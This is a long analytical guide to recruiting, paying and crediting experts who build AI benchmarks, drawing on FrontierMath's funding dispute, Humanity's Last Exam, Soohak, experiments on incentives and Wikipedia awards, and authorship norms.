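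Another reply is that the benchmark may speed up AI but is still worthwhile because it informs the public. This is close to the view of Epoch AI itself, which says it chooses benchmarks by whether they improve public understanding of where AI is heading. Epoch AI accepts that some of its projects may advance AI, and takes no position as an organisation on whether that is good for society.

This is a reasonable defence of building FrontierMath, but it does little to justify exclusive access. The public learns from the scores, which Epoch AI could have published without giving any developer the solutions. Epoch AI concedes that exclusive access reduced confidence in the results for OpenAI's models, which made the scores less informative. The deal is easiest to defend if no other funder would have paid for the work. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders, but doesn't say what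 the others offered.

Experts who understand all this still disagree about whether to take part, so the organiser should let them decide for themselves. One FrontierMath mathematician, who had guessed from the start that OpenAI might be the sponsor, drafted an email pulling out but never sent it. Colleagues who hadn't guessed didn't get to make that choice. In a later comment on *Some lessons*, the mathematician called staying "the right call" but was still unsure whether the work had done more good than harm.

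### Epoch AI's later projects

In January 2025 Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June it also committed to keep ownership of future benchmarks, give AI companies equitable access to them, inform every contributor without waiting to be asked, and name the funders at each release. It has mostly kept these promises.

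The first test was Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems. OpenAI had commissioned this work by January, so the later promise about ownership did not apply, but the promise to tell contributors did. For a 2025 symposium where mathematicians finalised the problems, Epoch AI put up a page stating that OpenAI was paying and had access to the FrontierMath datasets, apart from a held-out set. The page did not mention who would own the problems. Confidentiality remained strict, and Scientific American reports that participants had to sign an agreement to communicate only through the messaging app Signal. But before they applied, they could find out which company would see their work.

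The terms changed much more for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems, each with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the pilot. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch AI is the sole owner and sells any party access to the verifiers. In its announcement of the pilot, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI promises to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively.

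Under the announced terms, contributors remain free to work on their own problems, and a buyer whose model solves one must notify the contributor. The contributor, the buyer and Epoch AI then share the right to publish the solution.

Epoch AI reports on its project page that OpenAI is still the only buyer. That doesn't break the promise of equal access, because any other company could also become a buyer. But Epoch lists no price there and asks buyers to get in touch, so outsiders can't easily check that everyone would get the same terms.

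Epoch AI's call for new problems on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel, gives less information. It offers a paid contract but doesn't mention the funder or the sale of verifier access. Epoch AI may explain both in the discussion before a contract, which would satisfy its promise. Including them in the call would be safer, because people will have already described their problem by the time they discuss a contract.

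Two later benchmarks reduce the access problem by making most or all of their material public. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a programming test, names the evaluation organisation METR as its funder. Anyone can download 22 of its 25 target programs, and Epoch AI keeps the other three private. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) publishes all 68 of its unsolved problems along with the testing code, so no developer has privileged access to either.

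The Erdős announcement, however, doesn't name a funder, even though Epoch AI had promised not to release a benchmark without naming one. Nor does it identify who paid for the more than $220,000 of computing used in attempts on the problems. General donations may have covered it, since Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing from July 2026. If so, one sentence saying so would have kept the promise. *Funders* also discloses two 2026 contracts with OpenAI, one for an audit of FrontierMath's data and one for the Open Problems verifiers, but not how much OpenAI paid.

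### A one-page terms sheet

The sheet below is for an imaginary nonprofit that wants experts to write 200 chemistry problems. An AI company, Developer A, is paying for the work. The last column shows how FrontierMath compared in its first months.

| Line | Example entry | FrontierMath in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Developer A pays the full cost. | OpenAI paid, but many contributors did not know that an AI company was involved. |
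| Owner | The nonprofit owns the problems and solutions. Authors may use the ideas in their own research. | OpenAI owned the commissioned problems. |
| Access | Developer A receives 150 problems with solutions. Other developers can buy the same access at the same price. The nonprofit withholds the other 50 problems and their solutions until it tests a model on them. | OpenAI was to receive every problem statement and about 250 solutions. No other developer had access. |
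| Permitted uses | Testing finished models only. A written contract bans training and tuning, and Developer A keeps a record of every run for the nonprofit to inspect. | OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems. |
| Confidentiality | Authors keep their problems secret for two years. They may tell anyone that they took part and who paid. | Authors had to keep their problems secret. |
| Publication | The nonprofit publishes all scores and names Developer A in the first version of its paper. | Epoch AI could publish scores but needed permission to name OpenAI. |
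| Changes | The nonprofit tells every author before new terms take effect. Authors may withdraw any problem it has not yet shared, and keep their fee. | Many contributors were still unaware of OpenAI's role after the public acknowledgement. |

The lines on funder, owner and access would have prevented most of the dispute, because the main complaint was that mathematicians had worked for OpenAI without knowing it. The line on permitted uses would have dealt with much of the remaining worry about tuning and training. The line on changes would have helped after 20 December, when Epoch AI could have written to every contributor on the day it updated the paper. No notice can make a developer forget a problem it has already seen, so the example lets authors withdraw only problems that the nonprofit hasn't shared.

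Some experts will decline after reading who pays for the work and who will use it. The organiser then has to send more invitations, but that is less work than replacing a trained reviewer halfway through the project.

If a funder insists on anonymity, the first line can still read "an AI developer that we cannot name until publication". Epoch AI's official statement suggests that it could have told contributors at least that much. This would have let anyone unwilling to work for an unnamed developer decline, though it would not have been enough for someone who objects to one particular company. An organiser that wants to name the funder should write the sheet before signing with them, while it can still refuse a contract that would stop it from showing the sheet to contributors.

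## Deciding how to pay

An organiser can pay experts for their time, for each item that passes review, or only for the best items. Two schemes with the same total cost can attract different people and encourage different work. The choice of scheme also determines who loses out when the organiser rejects an item.

| Scheme | What it rewards | Who bears the risk of rejection | How people game it |
|---|---|---|---|
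| No pay | Interest in the work, and any credit or access that comes with it | The expert, who loses the time | Doing just enough to get the credit |
| Fixed honorarium or research grant | Agreeing to take part and finishing | The organiser | Rushing, or passing the work to an assistant |
| Hourly rate | Time spent | The organiser | Working slowly or reporting extra hours |
| Price per accepted item | Items that pass the checks | The expert | Submitting many variants of one idea, or having a model write them |
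| Prizes | The few items that the judges like best | The expert, who may earn nothing even for an accepted item | Entering many long shots |

### Who pays for rejected work

A price per accepted item usually looks more generous than it is. If an item takes h hours to write and the organiser accepts a fraction p of submissions, an expert who gets a price P for each accepted item earns pP/h per hour on average. To provide an average wage of w, the organiser has to offer:

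P = wh / p

If an item takes five hours to write, 40% of items are accepted and the target wage is $90 an hour, the price per accepted item is 90 × 5 / 0.4 = $1,125. If better models make the difficulty filter harder to pass and acceptance falls to 10%, the price has to rise to $4,500, even though items take no longer to write. If the organiser keeps the price at $1,125, the average wage falls to $22.50 an hour, and the organiser may not notice.

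Experts' earnings also vary widely around the average. At 40% acceptance, an expert who writes three items has a 22% chance of earning nothing for 15 hours of work. The organiser can reduce this risk by paying $200 for every serious submission and $625 more on acceptance. Each accepted item still costs $1,125 on average, because the organiser pays for 2.5 submissions per accepted item. Paying for submissions would attract junk in an open call, so it works best with invited experts or with outlines that the organiser has already approved.

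An organiser who pays by the hour pays for all rejected work and revisions. *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 928 financial research tasks that the AI company Rogo commissioned from 52 authors and 12 reviewers. Most were current or former investment bankers and private equity investors. Rogo found them through a staffing company and professional networks, and paid them by the hour.

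A reviewer redid the calculation behind each answer, and the author revised the task until both agreed. At least 81% of the tasks received substantive comments or edits. An author paid per accepted item would have had a reason to resist each new round of revision, since every extra hour lowers the effective wage. But with hourly pay, nobody has a financial reason to give up on a hopeless item, so the organiser needs to cap the hours.

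A fixed honorarium is simpler to run and doesn't depend on the verdict, which matters most for referees. One example is the research funding First Proof gave its referees. A fixed honorarium works less well when the workload is uncertain, because a referee who expected five hours of reading and got 20 earns a quarter of the hourly rate they expected.

### The prizes in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam offered 50 prizes of $5,000 and 500 prizes of $500, for a total of $500,000. That is about $7 for each of the roughly 70,000 logged attempts to write a question, or about $38 for each of the roughly 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers. That $38 would buy about 26 minutes of an expert's time at $90 an hour.

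The $7 figure makes the deal look worse than it was, because an attempt could be a question that someone typed in and abandoned a minute later. People who got questions into the exam also had fairly good odds of winning a prize. There were enough prizes for 22% of the 2,500 public questions, although some could go to questions in the private set.

The prizes were cheap for the organisers. If each question that reached review took three hours to write, paying $90 an hour for that time would have cost about $3.5 million, or seven times the prize pool. Most of that money would have gone to questions that never made it into the public exam. Under the prize system, contributors bore the cost of the time they spent on those questions.

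Cesare Ardito, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who had two questions accepted, gave three reasons for taking part in a blog post. The first was the prizes and co-authorship of the paper. The second was that the project seemed fair, because it appeared to aim for the best questions while similar projects aimed for as many as possible. The third was the website, which tried each question on up to five models in one browser tab. Some of those models were not free elsewhere, and Ardito wrote that "this alone was great!"

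An economist who won no prize gave similar reasons in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*. The economist wanted to see where the best models were strong and weak, and to appear on an important paper. The prize pool had "seemed incredibly generous" until Scale AI, one of the two organisers, sold Meta a 49% stake in itself for $14.8 billion. Experts apparently judge an offer partly by how much they think the organiser is making.

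Both accounts come from people whose questions were accepted. Someone who spent a weekend writing questions and got nothing had less reason to write about it, so the typical contributor was probably less happy than these two. Free access to strong models may also appeal less to experts who already pay for one.

In these accounts, contributors also adapted to the rules. Ardito moved towards obscure material after finding that models could answer hard questions on popular topics but struggled with little-known theorems from a small branch of algebra. The economist and a young son found that all the models failed to calculate certain hyperfactorials, which are very large products of powers, but the human reviewers rejected that question as too simple. Without the reviewers, the scheme would have rewarded any question that models got wrong, even if it didn't test expertise.

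The Center for AI Safety's call for questions, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, said the organisers might award prizes for quality or for novelty compared with other questions. Rewarding novelty gives people less reason to submit many versions of one idea. But it also makes the outcome harder to predict, because a question's novelty depends on what everyone else submits.

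### Soohak's price per accepted question

Soohak is a set of mathematics questions that a mostly Korean team assembled in late 2025 for a government competition to develop Korean AI models. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SOOHAK* that the project had about $550,000 in public funding and a pool of $260,000 for contributors. The organisers paid between $36 and $3,623 per accepted question and limited each person to $20,000.

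The payment for a question depended mainly on which models failed it. Questions that only small or medium-sized models failed went into an easier set, Soohak-Mini. Questions that the large open models also failed could enter the better-paid Challenge set. Contributors therefore could not be sure what they would be paid before writing a question. The organisers also stopped paying for a set once they had filled its quota, so a contributor could submit a good question too late to be paid.

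Contributors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a copyright transfer before they could be paid. The organisers paid only after a question had passed vetting and they had confirmed which set it belonged to. Once a question was accepted, the project owned all rights to it, its solution and the source files. The author could not reuse, publish or adapt any of this material. These terms are hard on a mathematician whose question grew out of current research.

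As a useful protection, the organisers let contributors withdraw a question after the checks, for example if it failed to reach the better-paid set. The organisers then deleted the question immediately, and no more than two people on the project had ever seen it.

The number of contributors needs care, because the paper combines two groups. The full collection had 105:

- 86 came through the project's own submission system. The organisers had approached 72 of them directly, and 14 had found the website themselves. Another 15 people submitted questions but had none accepted.
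- 19 wrote for a separate project, ScienceBench, from which the organisers bought 112 problems in bulk.

The prices and signed agreements above applied to the first group. The paper doesn't report what the ScienceBench contributors earned. It also gives two smaller totals, 64 and 68, for the people who wrote its harder questions.

Among the contributors the organisers invited, the five who submitted the most questions were all students. Together they submitted 434, mostly for the lowest-paid category. The five highest earners were different people, mostly faculty members, and most of their questions went into the Challenge set. They made up 6% of the invited contributors and received about 26% of the pool, which was $68,000 in total, or $13,600 each on average. Contributors who came through the website earned far less, and the top three received $1,703 between them.

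Higher prices may have helped draw professors towards hard questions. But only selected faculty, postdocs, PhD students and a few International Mathematical Olympiad medallists could submit to the Challenge set through this system, so some of the students may have written easy questions because the hard set was closed to them.

The prices discouraged contributors from writing some kinds of question. Original contest-style mathematics problems took a long time to write and rarely earned the higher price, because models often solved them. Contributors found it more reliable to build questions from specialist research papers. For the easier set, many adapted existing contest problems by changing the numbers or combining conditions.

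Son and colleagues also banned several people who tried to submit AI-written questions, and invited the five most prolific students to their office to check that the work was their own. Paying by the item requires checks like these.

A Challenge question often took a day or more to write. At $90 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $720, so the highest price would cover about five days and the lowest, $36, would cover 24 minutes.

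### Whether payment weakens other motives

Many experts would do some of this work for free because they find it interesting or think it matters. Paying them can weaken these motives, an effect called crowding out. If the effect is strong enough, experts can end up doing less work after an organiser starts paying them.

The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), *Pay Enough-Or Don't Pay At All*, a working paper published in a journal in 2000. They gave students at the University of Haifa 60 Israeli shekels, then worth about $17, to take an IQ test. One group received nothing more, and the others received an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels (roughly 3, 29 or 86 US cents) for each correct answer. The students offered 0.1 shekels did worse than those offered nothing per answer, and the two better-paid groups did best.

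In a later reanalysis quoted by the blog Decision Science News, the median was 24 correct answers for students paid 0.1 shekels per answer and 37 for those paid 1 shekel. This difference of 13 equals the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of the 1-shekel group, which were 28 and 41. In each of the two better-paid groups, the best student gave 34 more correct answers than the worst. Finding the right expert for an evaluation therefore probably matters more than fine-tuning the fee.

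In a second experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini studied 180 Israeli school pupils, aged about 16, who collected charity donations from door to door. Paying them reduced the amount they collected, though pupils paid at the higher rate collected more than those paid at the lower rate. Collecting for charity is closer to working on an AI safety evaluation than taking an IQ test is, because the pupils had a good cause to work for. But they were teenagers doing a simple job, and experts who need the income may see payment differently.

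One explanation, which Dessi and Rustichini (2011) say Gneezy and Rustichini favoured, is that people treat a payment as information about the task. If an organiser offers a biologist $5 to check a protocol, the biologist may conclude that the organiser doesn't think the check is worth much, which a request for a favour wouldn't imply. Dessi and Rustichini present the IQ test result as an exception to the standard prediction about pay and performance, which seems to hold in several other settings.

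The form of payment may matter as much as the amount. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Gneezy and Rustichini also summarised earlier psychology experiments. They reported that rewards significantly reduced people's interest in an activity only when the payment depended on performance, not when it was fixed. This favours honoraria for experts who already care about the project, although most tasks in such experiments are much shorter than an evaluation.

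In the most relevant experiment, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014, summarised on VoxEU) randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first group had six weeks to submit a report and the second had four. The third also had four weeks, and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

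The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about 12 days, and the $100 cut it by about eight more. Publishing the review times had a smaller effect overall, but it worked well on tenured professors, who responded less to cash. When the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were no slower than those given only the four-week deadline. None of the changes much affected the quality of the reports or how many people agreed to review.

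The experiment is good evidence that a modest payment to academics need not spoil their goodwill. The $100 was probably well below the market value of the time a report takes, but it rewarded punctuality rather than the report itself. Referees could control whether they were on time, and editors could check it without any judgement. The experiment is weaker evidence about paying for accepted items, because experts can't control whether an item is accepted and deciding whether to accept it takes judgement.

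These studies suggest that pay helps when it is large enough to take seriously and depends on something experts can control. It is most likely to do harm when people who would have helped out of interest are given a token sum for each correct answer. An organiser with only $50 for ten hours of reviewing should ask for the work as a favour and spend the money on something else.

### What data vendors pay in 2026

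Many of the people a nonprofit wants to recruit can now sell the same skills to a data vendor. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for red-teaming and AI safety work, and the same for mathematics and science. These figures cover vendor roles open to US residents between 7 November and 4 December 2026.

Rates vary widely between vendors. The median for red-teaming was $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery. The medians for medicine and nursing, across all countries, ranged from $37 to $180. An expert who asks for $150 may therefore have an offer at that rate, even if the market median is much lower.

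Some specialists can ask for more. In October 2026, PYMNTS cited a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering $400 an hour to attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Some contractors earn $1,000 an hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) found that platforms offer professionals $100 an hour or more for work such as reviewing a model's writing. Mercor had just raised another $250 million, so it can probably keep recruiting for some time.

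Vendors also compete directly for people who can build evaluations. A December 2026 Mercor listing, *Geophysics Expert* on AITraining.jobs, offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of AI models on mineral exploration data. A nonprofit building an evaluation needs the same kind of work, apart from the subject.

Matching these rates is expensive. GDPval needs 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour, so at $90 an hour the referees would cost at least $178,000 per model. A nonprofit that plans to test ten models a year would need almost $1.8 million for referees alone.

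A contractor's earnings depend on how long the work lasts as well as the advertised rate, and the work can stop without warning. In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a large project to help train AI for Meta. More than 5,000 people had worked on it at its peak, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Several contractors said they had recently been told the project would last until the end of the year. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but didn't say which details were wrong.

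Contractors who lost their places told Business Insider that Mercor then offered them similar work for less money. Some felt they could not refuse. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins quotes a worker as saying, "We needed to have the guaranteed income, even if it's demoralizing."

Smaller cancellations can be just as abrupt. The Mercor contractor who never learned who "the client" was had been on the project for two days when it paused. A few days later, a supervisor announced it was over. The contractor had been saving for the first and last month's rent on an apartment.

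A nonprofit can use this when it recruits. Suppose it offers $70 an hour for 40 guaranteed hours, or $2,800. A vendor offers $90 an hour for the same 40 hours but has an even chance of cancelling halfway through, so its offer is worth $2,700 on average. An expert who can easily fill the cancelled hours will still prefer the vendor, while someone who has turned down other work to make room may prefer the nonprofit.

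The guarantee has to be in writing and should state the number of hours, the payment date and what the expert receives if the organiser cancels. A nonprofit whose funding is uncertain should promise fewer hours, because it will lose its main advantage if it cancels as suddenly as a vendor does.

Some experts refuse all vendor contracts because they don't want to train commercial models, but will accept less pay from a project whose purpose they support. Their willingness to accept less doesn't justify paying them badly. An organiser who relies on it will also recruit mostly people with secure salaries, and miss postdocs and freelance security researchers who can't afford to work for less.

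### Choosing a scheme for each task

The best payment scheme depends on how long the task takes, how many people could do it, and whether the organiser can judge the result. Most large evaluations will need more than one scheme.

Prizes work well for writing test items across many subjects, when the organiser wants a wide range of ideas and can review thousands of submissions. The call for submissions should state the number of prizes and the likely odds of winning. Many medium prizes are usually better than a few huge ones because they give most contributors a realistic chance.

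If only five or ten people can write items in a narrow field, the organiser needs to keep those whose first item fails. It should pay a fee for each agreed submission and more if the item is accepted, or pay by the hour up to a limit. It should also pay more when the difficulty filter gets harder to pass.

**Reviewing other people's items.** Reviewers should earn the same whether they accept or reject an item, because paying only for accepted items would give them a reason to approve bad ones. An hourly rate with a cap suits items that vary in length, and a fixed fee is easier when items are all similar.

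A fixed honorarium per batch is usually enough for refereeing models' answers, if the organiser has tested how long a batch takes. The journal experiment suggests setting a short deadline first, since it costs nothing, and adding a bonus for meeting it if the results are urgent.

**Taking part in a human baseline.** Soohak paid its 25 participants a flat $340 for a session of about 4.5 hours, or roughly $76 an hour. A flat fee gets people to attend but doesn't reward effort, and if bored experts set a low baseline, the models look better than they are. The organiser can add a bonus for correct answers, but it should be big enough to matter, because a bonus of a few cents per answer could lower the experts' scores.

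Organisers should pay red-teamers a base hourly rate, because a careful attack that fails is also useful evidence about the model. A bonus for each new kind of weakness they find can encourage persistence. If organisers pay only for successful attacks, experts will concentrate on the easiest weaknesses and submit the same trick in many forms.

**Answering a short question about an earlier item.** The organiser doesn't need to pay an author for ten minutes of work, and the paperwork might take longer than the answer. Once an author spends several hours a year on these questions, the organiser should offer a fixed annual fee.

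## Giving credit

Besides money, an organiser can offer experts public credit. It costs little to give, and it can help an expert show an employer that a week spent on somebody else's test was worthwhile. Its value depends on the expert's career, so the last three columns of this table are rough judgements.

| Form of credit | What readers learn | Professor | Student | Industry specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
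| Authorship | The person is an author | Little as one name among 1,000, a lot as a lead author | Often a first major publication | Useful if the employer values papers and allows it |
| Named consortium | The person belonged to a group | Less than authorship, because the byline shows only the group | Still worth listing on a CV | Much the same as authorship |
| Contribution statement | Who did which job | Supports a promotion case | Shows work beyond a single question | Documents a skill such as red-teaming |
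| Name on each item | Who wrote a particular question | Respect from the few people who can judge it | Something to discuss at an interview | The same, if the employer allows it |
| Public ranking | Who contributed most, or best | Little gain, and some embarrassment in 40th place | Valuable near the top | Valuable near the top, especially in cyber security, where contests are common |
| Award | The organiser valued the work | A minor honour | A more noticeable honour | Something to show a manager |

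Organisers can combine these forms of credit. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 authors and marks two as lead authors, eight as top contributors and seven as advisors. The "top contributor" label is useful to a student who did far more than most of the others but didn't lead the project. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues) prints sample questions with each writer's first name, surname initial and institution.

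Public rankings are less common in this field. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, propose one for PeerBench, a prototype platform where contributors would earn reputation scores. They also complain that machine learning gives building datasets lower status than building models. If they are right, a computer scientist gains less from co-authoring a test than from co-authoring a model, however generous the organiser is with authorship.

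### The author list of Humanity's Last Exam

For Humanity's Last Exam, one accepted question was enough to earn co-authorship. The 2025 paper has about 1,100 names in four groups:

| Group | Names | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Organising team | 22 | Designed and ran the project |
| Dataset contributors | About 720 | Wrote questions |
| Late contributors | About 300 | Wrote questions after the first release |
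| Auditors | 62 | Solved a sample of questions to look for errors |

Co-authorship was a good offer for someone with few publications. Economist Writing Every Day reports that the paper had 91 citations within a few months, more than most students' papers ever get.

Under this rule, someone with one accepted question gets the same authorship as someone with 30, though further questions improve the odds of a prize. This suited organisers who wanted to cover more than a hundred subjects, because many people with one question each usually know more fields than a few people with dozens. It would suit a long project less well, since experts can earn full credit in the first week and then have little reason to stay.

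People whose questions were rejected got no authorship, even when the questions nearly qualified. About 6,000 of the 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers became candidates for the final set.

The author list also has no heading for reviewers. The organisers estimated in their instructions that each review would take three to five minutes. With one to three first-round reviews for each of the 13,000 questions, the first round would have taken between 650 and 3,250 hours. Some reviewers may be listed because they also wrote questions, but readers can't identify them as reviewers. The organisers did recognise the most thorough first-round reviewers by choosing them to help select the final questions, but nobody outside the project can see that recognition.

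An organiser can fix this by deciding how many reviews earn the same credit as writing one question. If a question takes three hours to write, a reviewer working at the speed in those instructions could complete 36 to 60 reviews in the same time. The organiser could then offer authorship for one accepted question or 50 useful reviews. Someone has to judge which reviews are useful, because simply counting them would reward rushing.

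The exam's paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 under a new title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Its byline lists three groups: the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium. Individual names appear at the end of the paper.

The *Nature* version still describes the offer of authorship for an accepted question, but under its broader contribution statement, members of the consortium may have written a question, helped refine the dataset or assisted with evaluations. This allows credit for people who improved the exam without writing questions. However, the statement doesn't specify which members did what, so a reviewer in the consortium is no easier to identify than before.

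The new version also removes some information. It lists late contributors after the earlier ones without a separate heading, which they probably welcome. The auditors, whom Phan and colleagues describe as students recruited from leading American universities, now appear under Scale AI. Without the more informative "auditor" credit, readers can't tell that these students checked the questions, and could easily mistake them for the company's permanent staff.

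### Whether one question makes someone an author

The most widely used authorship criteria come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, and many journals outside medicine follow similar rules. An author must meet all four:

1. Make a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content.
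3. Approve the final version.
4. Agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates any doubts about its accuracy or integrity.

A chemist who wrote one accepted question for Humanity's Last Exam and did nothing else contributed to the data, but only one of the 2,500 public questions, or 0.04%. Whether that contribution is "substantial" is debatable. The question may have taken a weekend and rare knowledge to write, but the results would be almost identical without it.

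The second criterion is harder to meet, because writing a question isn't the same as drafting or reviewing the paper. The chemist could meet it by reading a draft and sending serious comments. Approving the final version takes only an email. The chemist can easily take responsibility for their own question, but taking responsibility for the whole exam is a lot to ask of someone who has seen little of the rest.

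On a strict reading, this chemist belongs in the acknowledgements or in a list of non-author contributors. But the committee also says that organisers should not use the criteria to exclude people by denying them the chance to review a draft. An organiser who promises authorship for one item should therefore send every contributor the draft, allow at least two weeks for comments, and record who approves it. Contributors who don't reply can still appear in a separate list.

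A looser authorship rule is defensible if the paper explains it. Readers of a paper with 1,100 authors don't assume that each of them helped write it, and the experts supplied what the paper is about. But a hiring committee may see only the line on a CV and overestimate the person's contribution. A precise contribution statement reduces that risk while still crediting people who did a small job well.

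### Credit in large scientific collaborations

Particle physicists have dealt with long author lists for decades. In 2015, ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. At ATLAS, a new member usually qualifies for authorship by completing an agreed technical task over about a year. After that, their name goes on the experiment's papers, including those on analyses they had no direct part in.

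This system rewards the people who keep the detector working, which is similar to reviewing and repairing items in an evaluation. Under a similar rule, someone who spent a year correcting answer keys would be an author, while someone who sent in a single question would not. But the author list shows almost nothing about who had the main ideas, so physicists rely on internal records and letters of recommendation when they apply for jobs. Organizers who adopt long author lists for an evaluation have to be ready to write those letters.

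CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, defines 14 standard roles for describing who did what on a paper, including conceptualisation, investigation, data curation, software, validation, project administration, and writing the original draft. One person can hold several roles, and a paper can mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting. For an evaluation, writing items fits roughly under "investigation" or "data curation", and checking them is closest to "validation". Because the fit is loose, it helps to add a plain description such as "reviewed 140 virology questions".

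Psychologists have also used CRediT in very large teams. The Psychological Science Accelerator is a network of laboratories that run the same study in many countries, and a laboratory may contribute only by recruiting participants and collecting data. The network therefore sets out, before a study begins, what each collaborator must do to be an author. Writing down such a rule at the start of an evaluation also prevents many disputes over authorship.

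### An award for new Wikipedia editors

Two large experiments on Wikipedia tested whether credit changes what people do. In the first, reported in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) gave newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia an award with no cash value. Most editors use pseudonyms, so the award was unlikely to help their careers either.

Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, about 3,000 people edited a Wikipedia article for the first time. Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and people who had barely taken part, which left about 370 a month. A random 150 of these received the "Edelweiss with Star" award, which consisted of a small picture on their discussion page and a place on a public list of winners. Experienced Wikipedia editors endorsed the scheme by name. The final comparison covered 1,617 winners and 2,390 similar newcomers who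 received no award.

| Outcome | Award | No award |
|---|---|---|
| Any activity in the next month | 42% | 35% |
| Any activity in the next two months | 49% | 43% |
| Edited an article in the next month | 36% | 32% |
| Edited an article in the next two months | 43% | 40% |

The award kept about ten more people active in the next month for every 150 who received it. The winners' retention rate stayed higher in each of the next four quarters. This is strong evidence that a small public gesture can keep some volunteers involved, although most winners did nothing in the month after the award.

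Organisers should not plan on an award also adding seven percentage points to the return rate of an evaluation's referees. The original winners were newcomers to a community with a retention problem, and the award may have been their first sign that anybody had noticed their work. A professor who has refereed papers for 20 years needs less reassurance. If the return rate did rise by seven points, from 60% to 67%, the organiser would need 67 starters instead of 84 to have 30 left in the third round.

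Gallus could also randomise the award only because the losers probably didn't know it existed. Experienced editors chose who received a second, higher level of the award, since random selection might have discouraged earlier winners who hoped to win again and didn't. In a panel of 40 experts who know each other, everyone will notice who was left out. The organiser can avoid this by thanking each person for something specific, or by publishing a standard that anyone can meet, such as completing three rounds.

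### Persuading economists to improve Wikipedia

The participants in the second experiment were much more like the outside experts in an AI evaluation. In a draft of *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) describe emailing 3,974 academic economists between May and December 2016. Each had at least five papers in RePEc, a public archive of economics research. The email asked them to spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on Wikipedia articles in their field.

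The researchers randomly assigned each economist to one of six versions of the email, with 637 to 678 people in each group. Half the versions mentioned only that an average Wikipedia article gets 426 views a month. The other half added that the recommended articles had each received over 1,000. Within each half, one version offered no personal benefit, another said that the articles might cite the economist's own research, and the third added that a Wikipedia page for economics editors would acknowledge the economist's help.

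About 84% of the economists opened the email, and 45% of those who read the basic version agreed to help. Agreement rose to 51% when the email signalled that an article matched the economist's expertise, according to the published paper, *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (Chen, Farzan and colleagues, 2024). The University of Michigan's *Motivating experts to contribute to open content* (2024) reports that neither the promise of public recognition nor the larger readership made a difference to the response rate.

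None of the messages significantly changed what the economists contributed. Those who received articles closer to their own research wrote longer and better comments. The 2020 draft also listed public acknowledgement among the best predictors of a comment's quality, but the published version doesn't repeat this finding, so the finding is weak support for promising recognition.

It is not certain why mentioning citations worked. The draft treats it as a private benefit, because economists like to see their work cited, while the published paper treats it as a sign of a good match. The email conveyed both, and the experiment can't fully separate them. Either way, the practical advice for an organiser is to explain why this particular person is the right one to ask. "We have four questions on poxvirus assembly and you published on it last year" is better than "your contribution will be acknowledged".

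Many of the economists who agreed to help did not follow through. Even at the 45% rate, about 1,500 of those who opened the email said yes. Each had received five or six articles to comment on, but together they wrote only 1,097 comments, so at least a quarter of them must have written nothing. An organiser can expect fewer finished reviews than acceptances.

The two experiments are reasonably consistent. Gallus gave people an unexpected award after they had done some work, while Chen and colleagues promised busy economists an acknowledgement for work they had not started. That acknowledgement was also weak, because it appeared on a page that few of their colleagues would see. Authorship of a *Nature* paper is a much stronger reward, so neither result shows that authorship fails to attract experts. The results do suggest that an organiser should mention the match in the invitation and thank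 experts promptly afterwards.

### Experts whose work has to stay secret

Experts usually get credit for work that other people can see. A virologist who writes questions about making a pathogen more dangerous can't publish them, and may not want strangers to know about the job. The organiser has to decide separately whether to keep secret the questions, the contributors' names, and who wrote which questions.

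Authorship still works as credit if only the items are secret. Questions from late contributors to Humanity's Last Exam went into a private set that outsiders can't read, but the contributors are named in *Nature*, so readers can check their claim to have written for the exam.

A test on dangerous topics can name its contributors without revealing who wrote which question. WMDP is a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. Its makers removed especially sensitive material before releasing it. Phan and colleagues name all 57 of its authors in their reference list, but the list doesn't link them to individual questions. An attacker who saw a name next to a question about a specific pathogen would know whom to approach for help with it. A name among 57 reveals much less, especially if the expert already publishes in the field.

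Experts can also lose this kind of credit when a citation is shortened. When the paper on Humanity's Last Exam moved to *Nature*, its reference to WMDP became "Li, N. et al.", which dropped the other 56 names. An expert who needs recognition from an employer shouldn't have to rely on citations for it.

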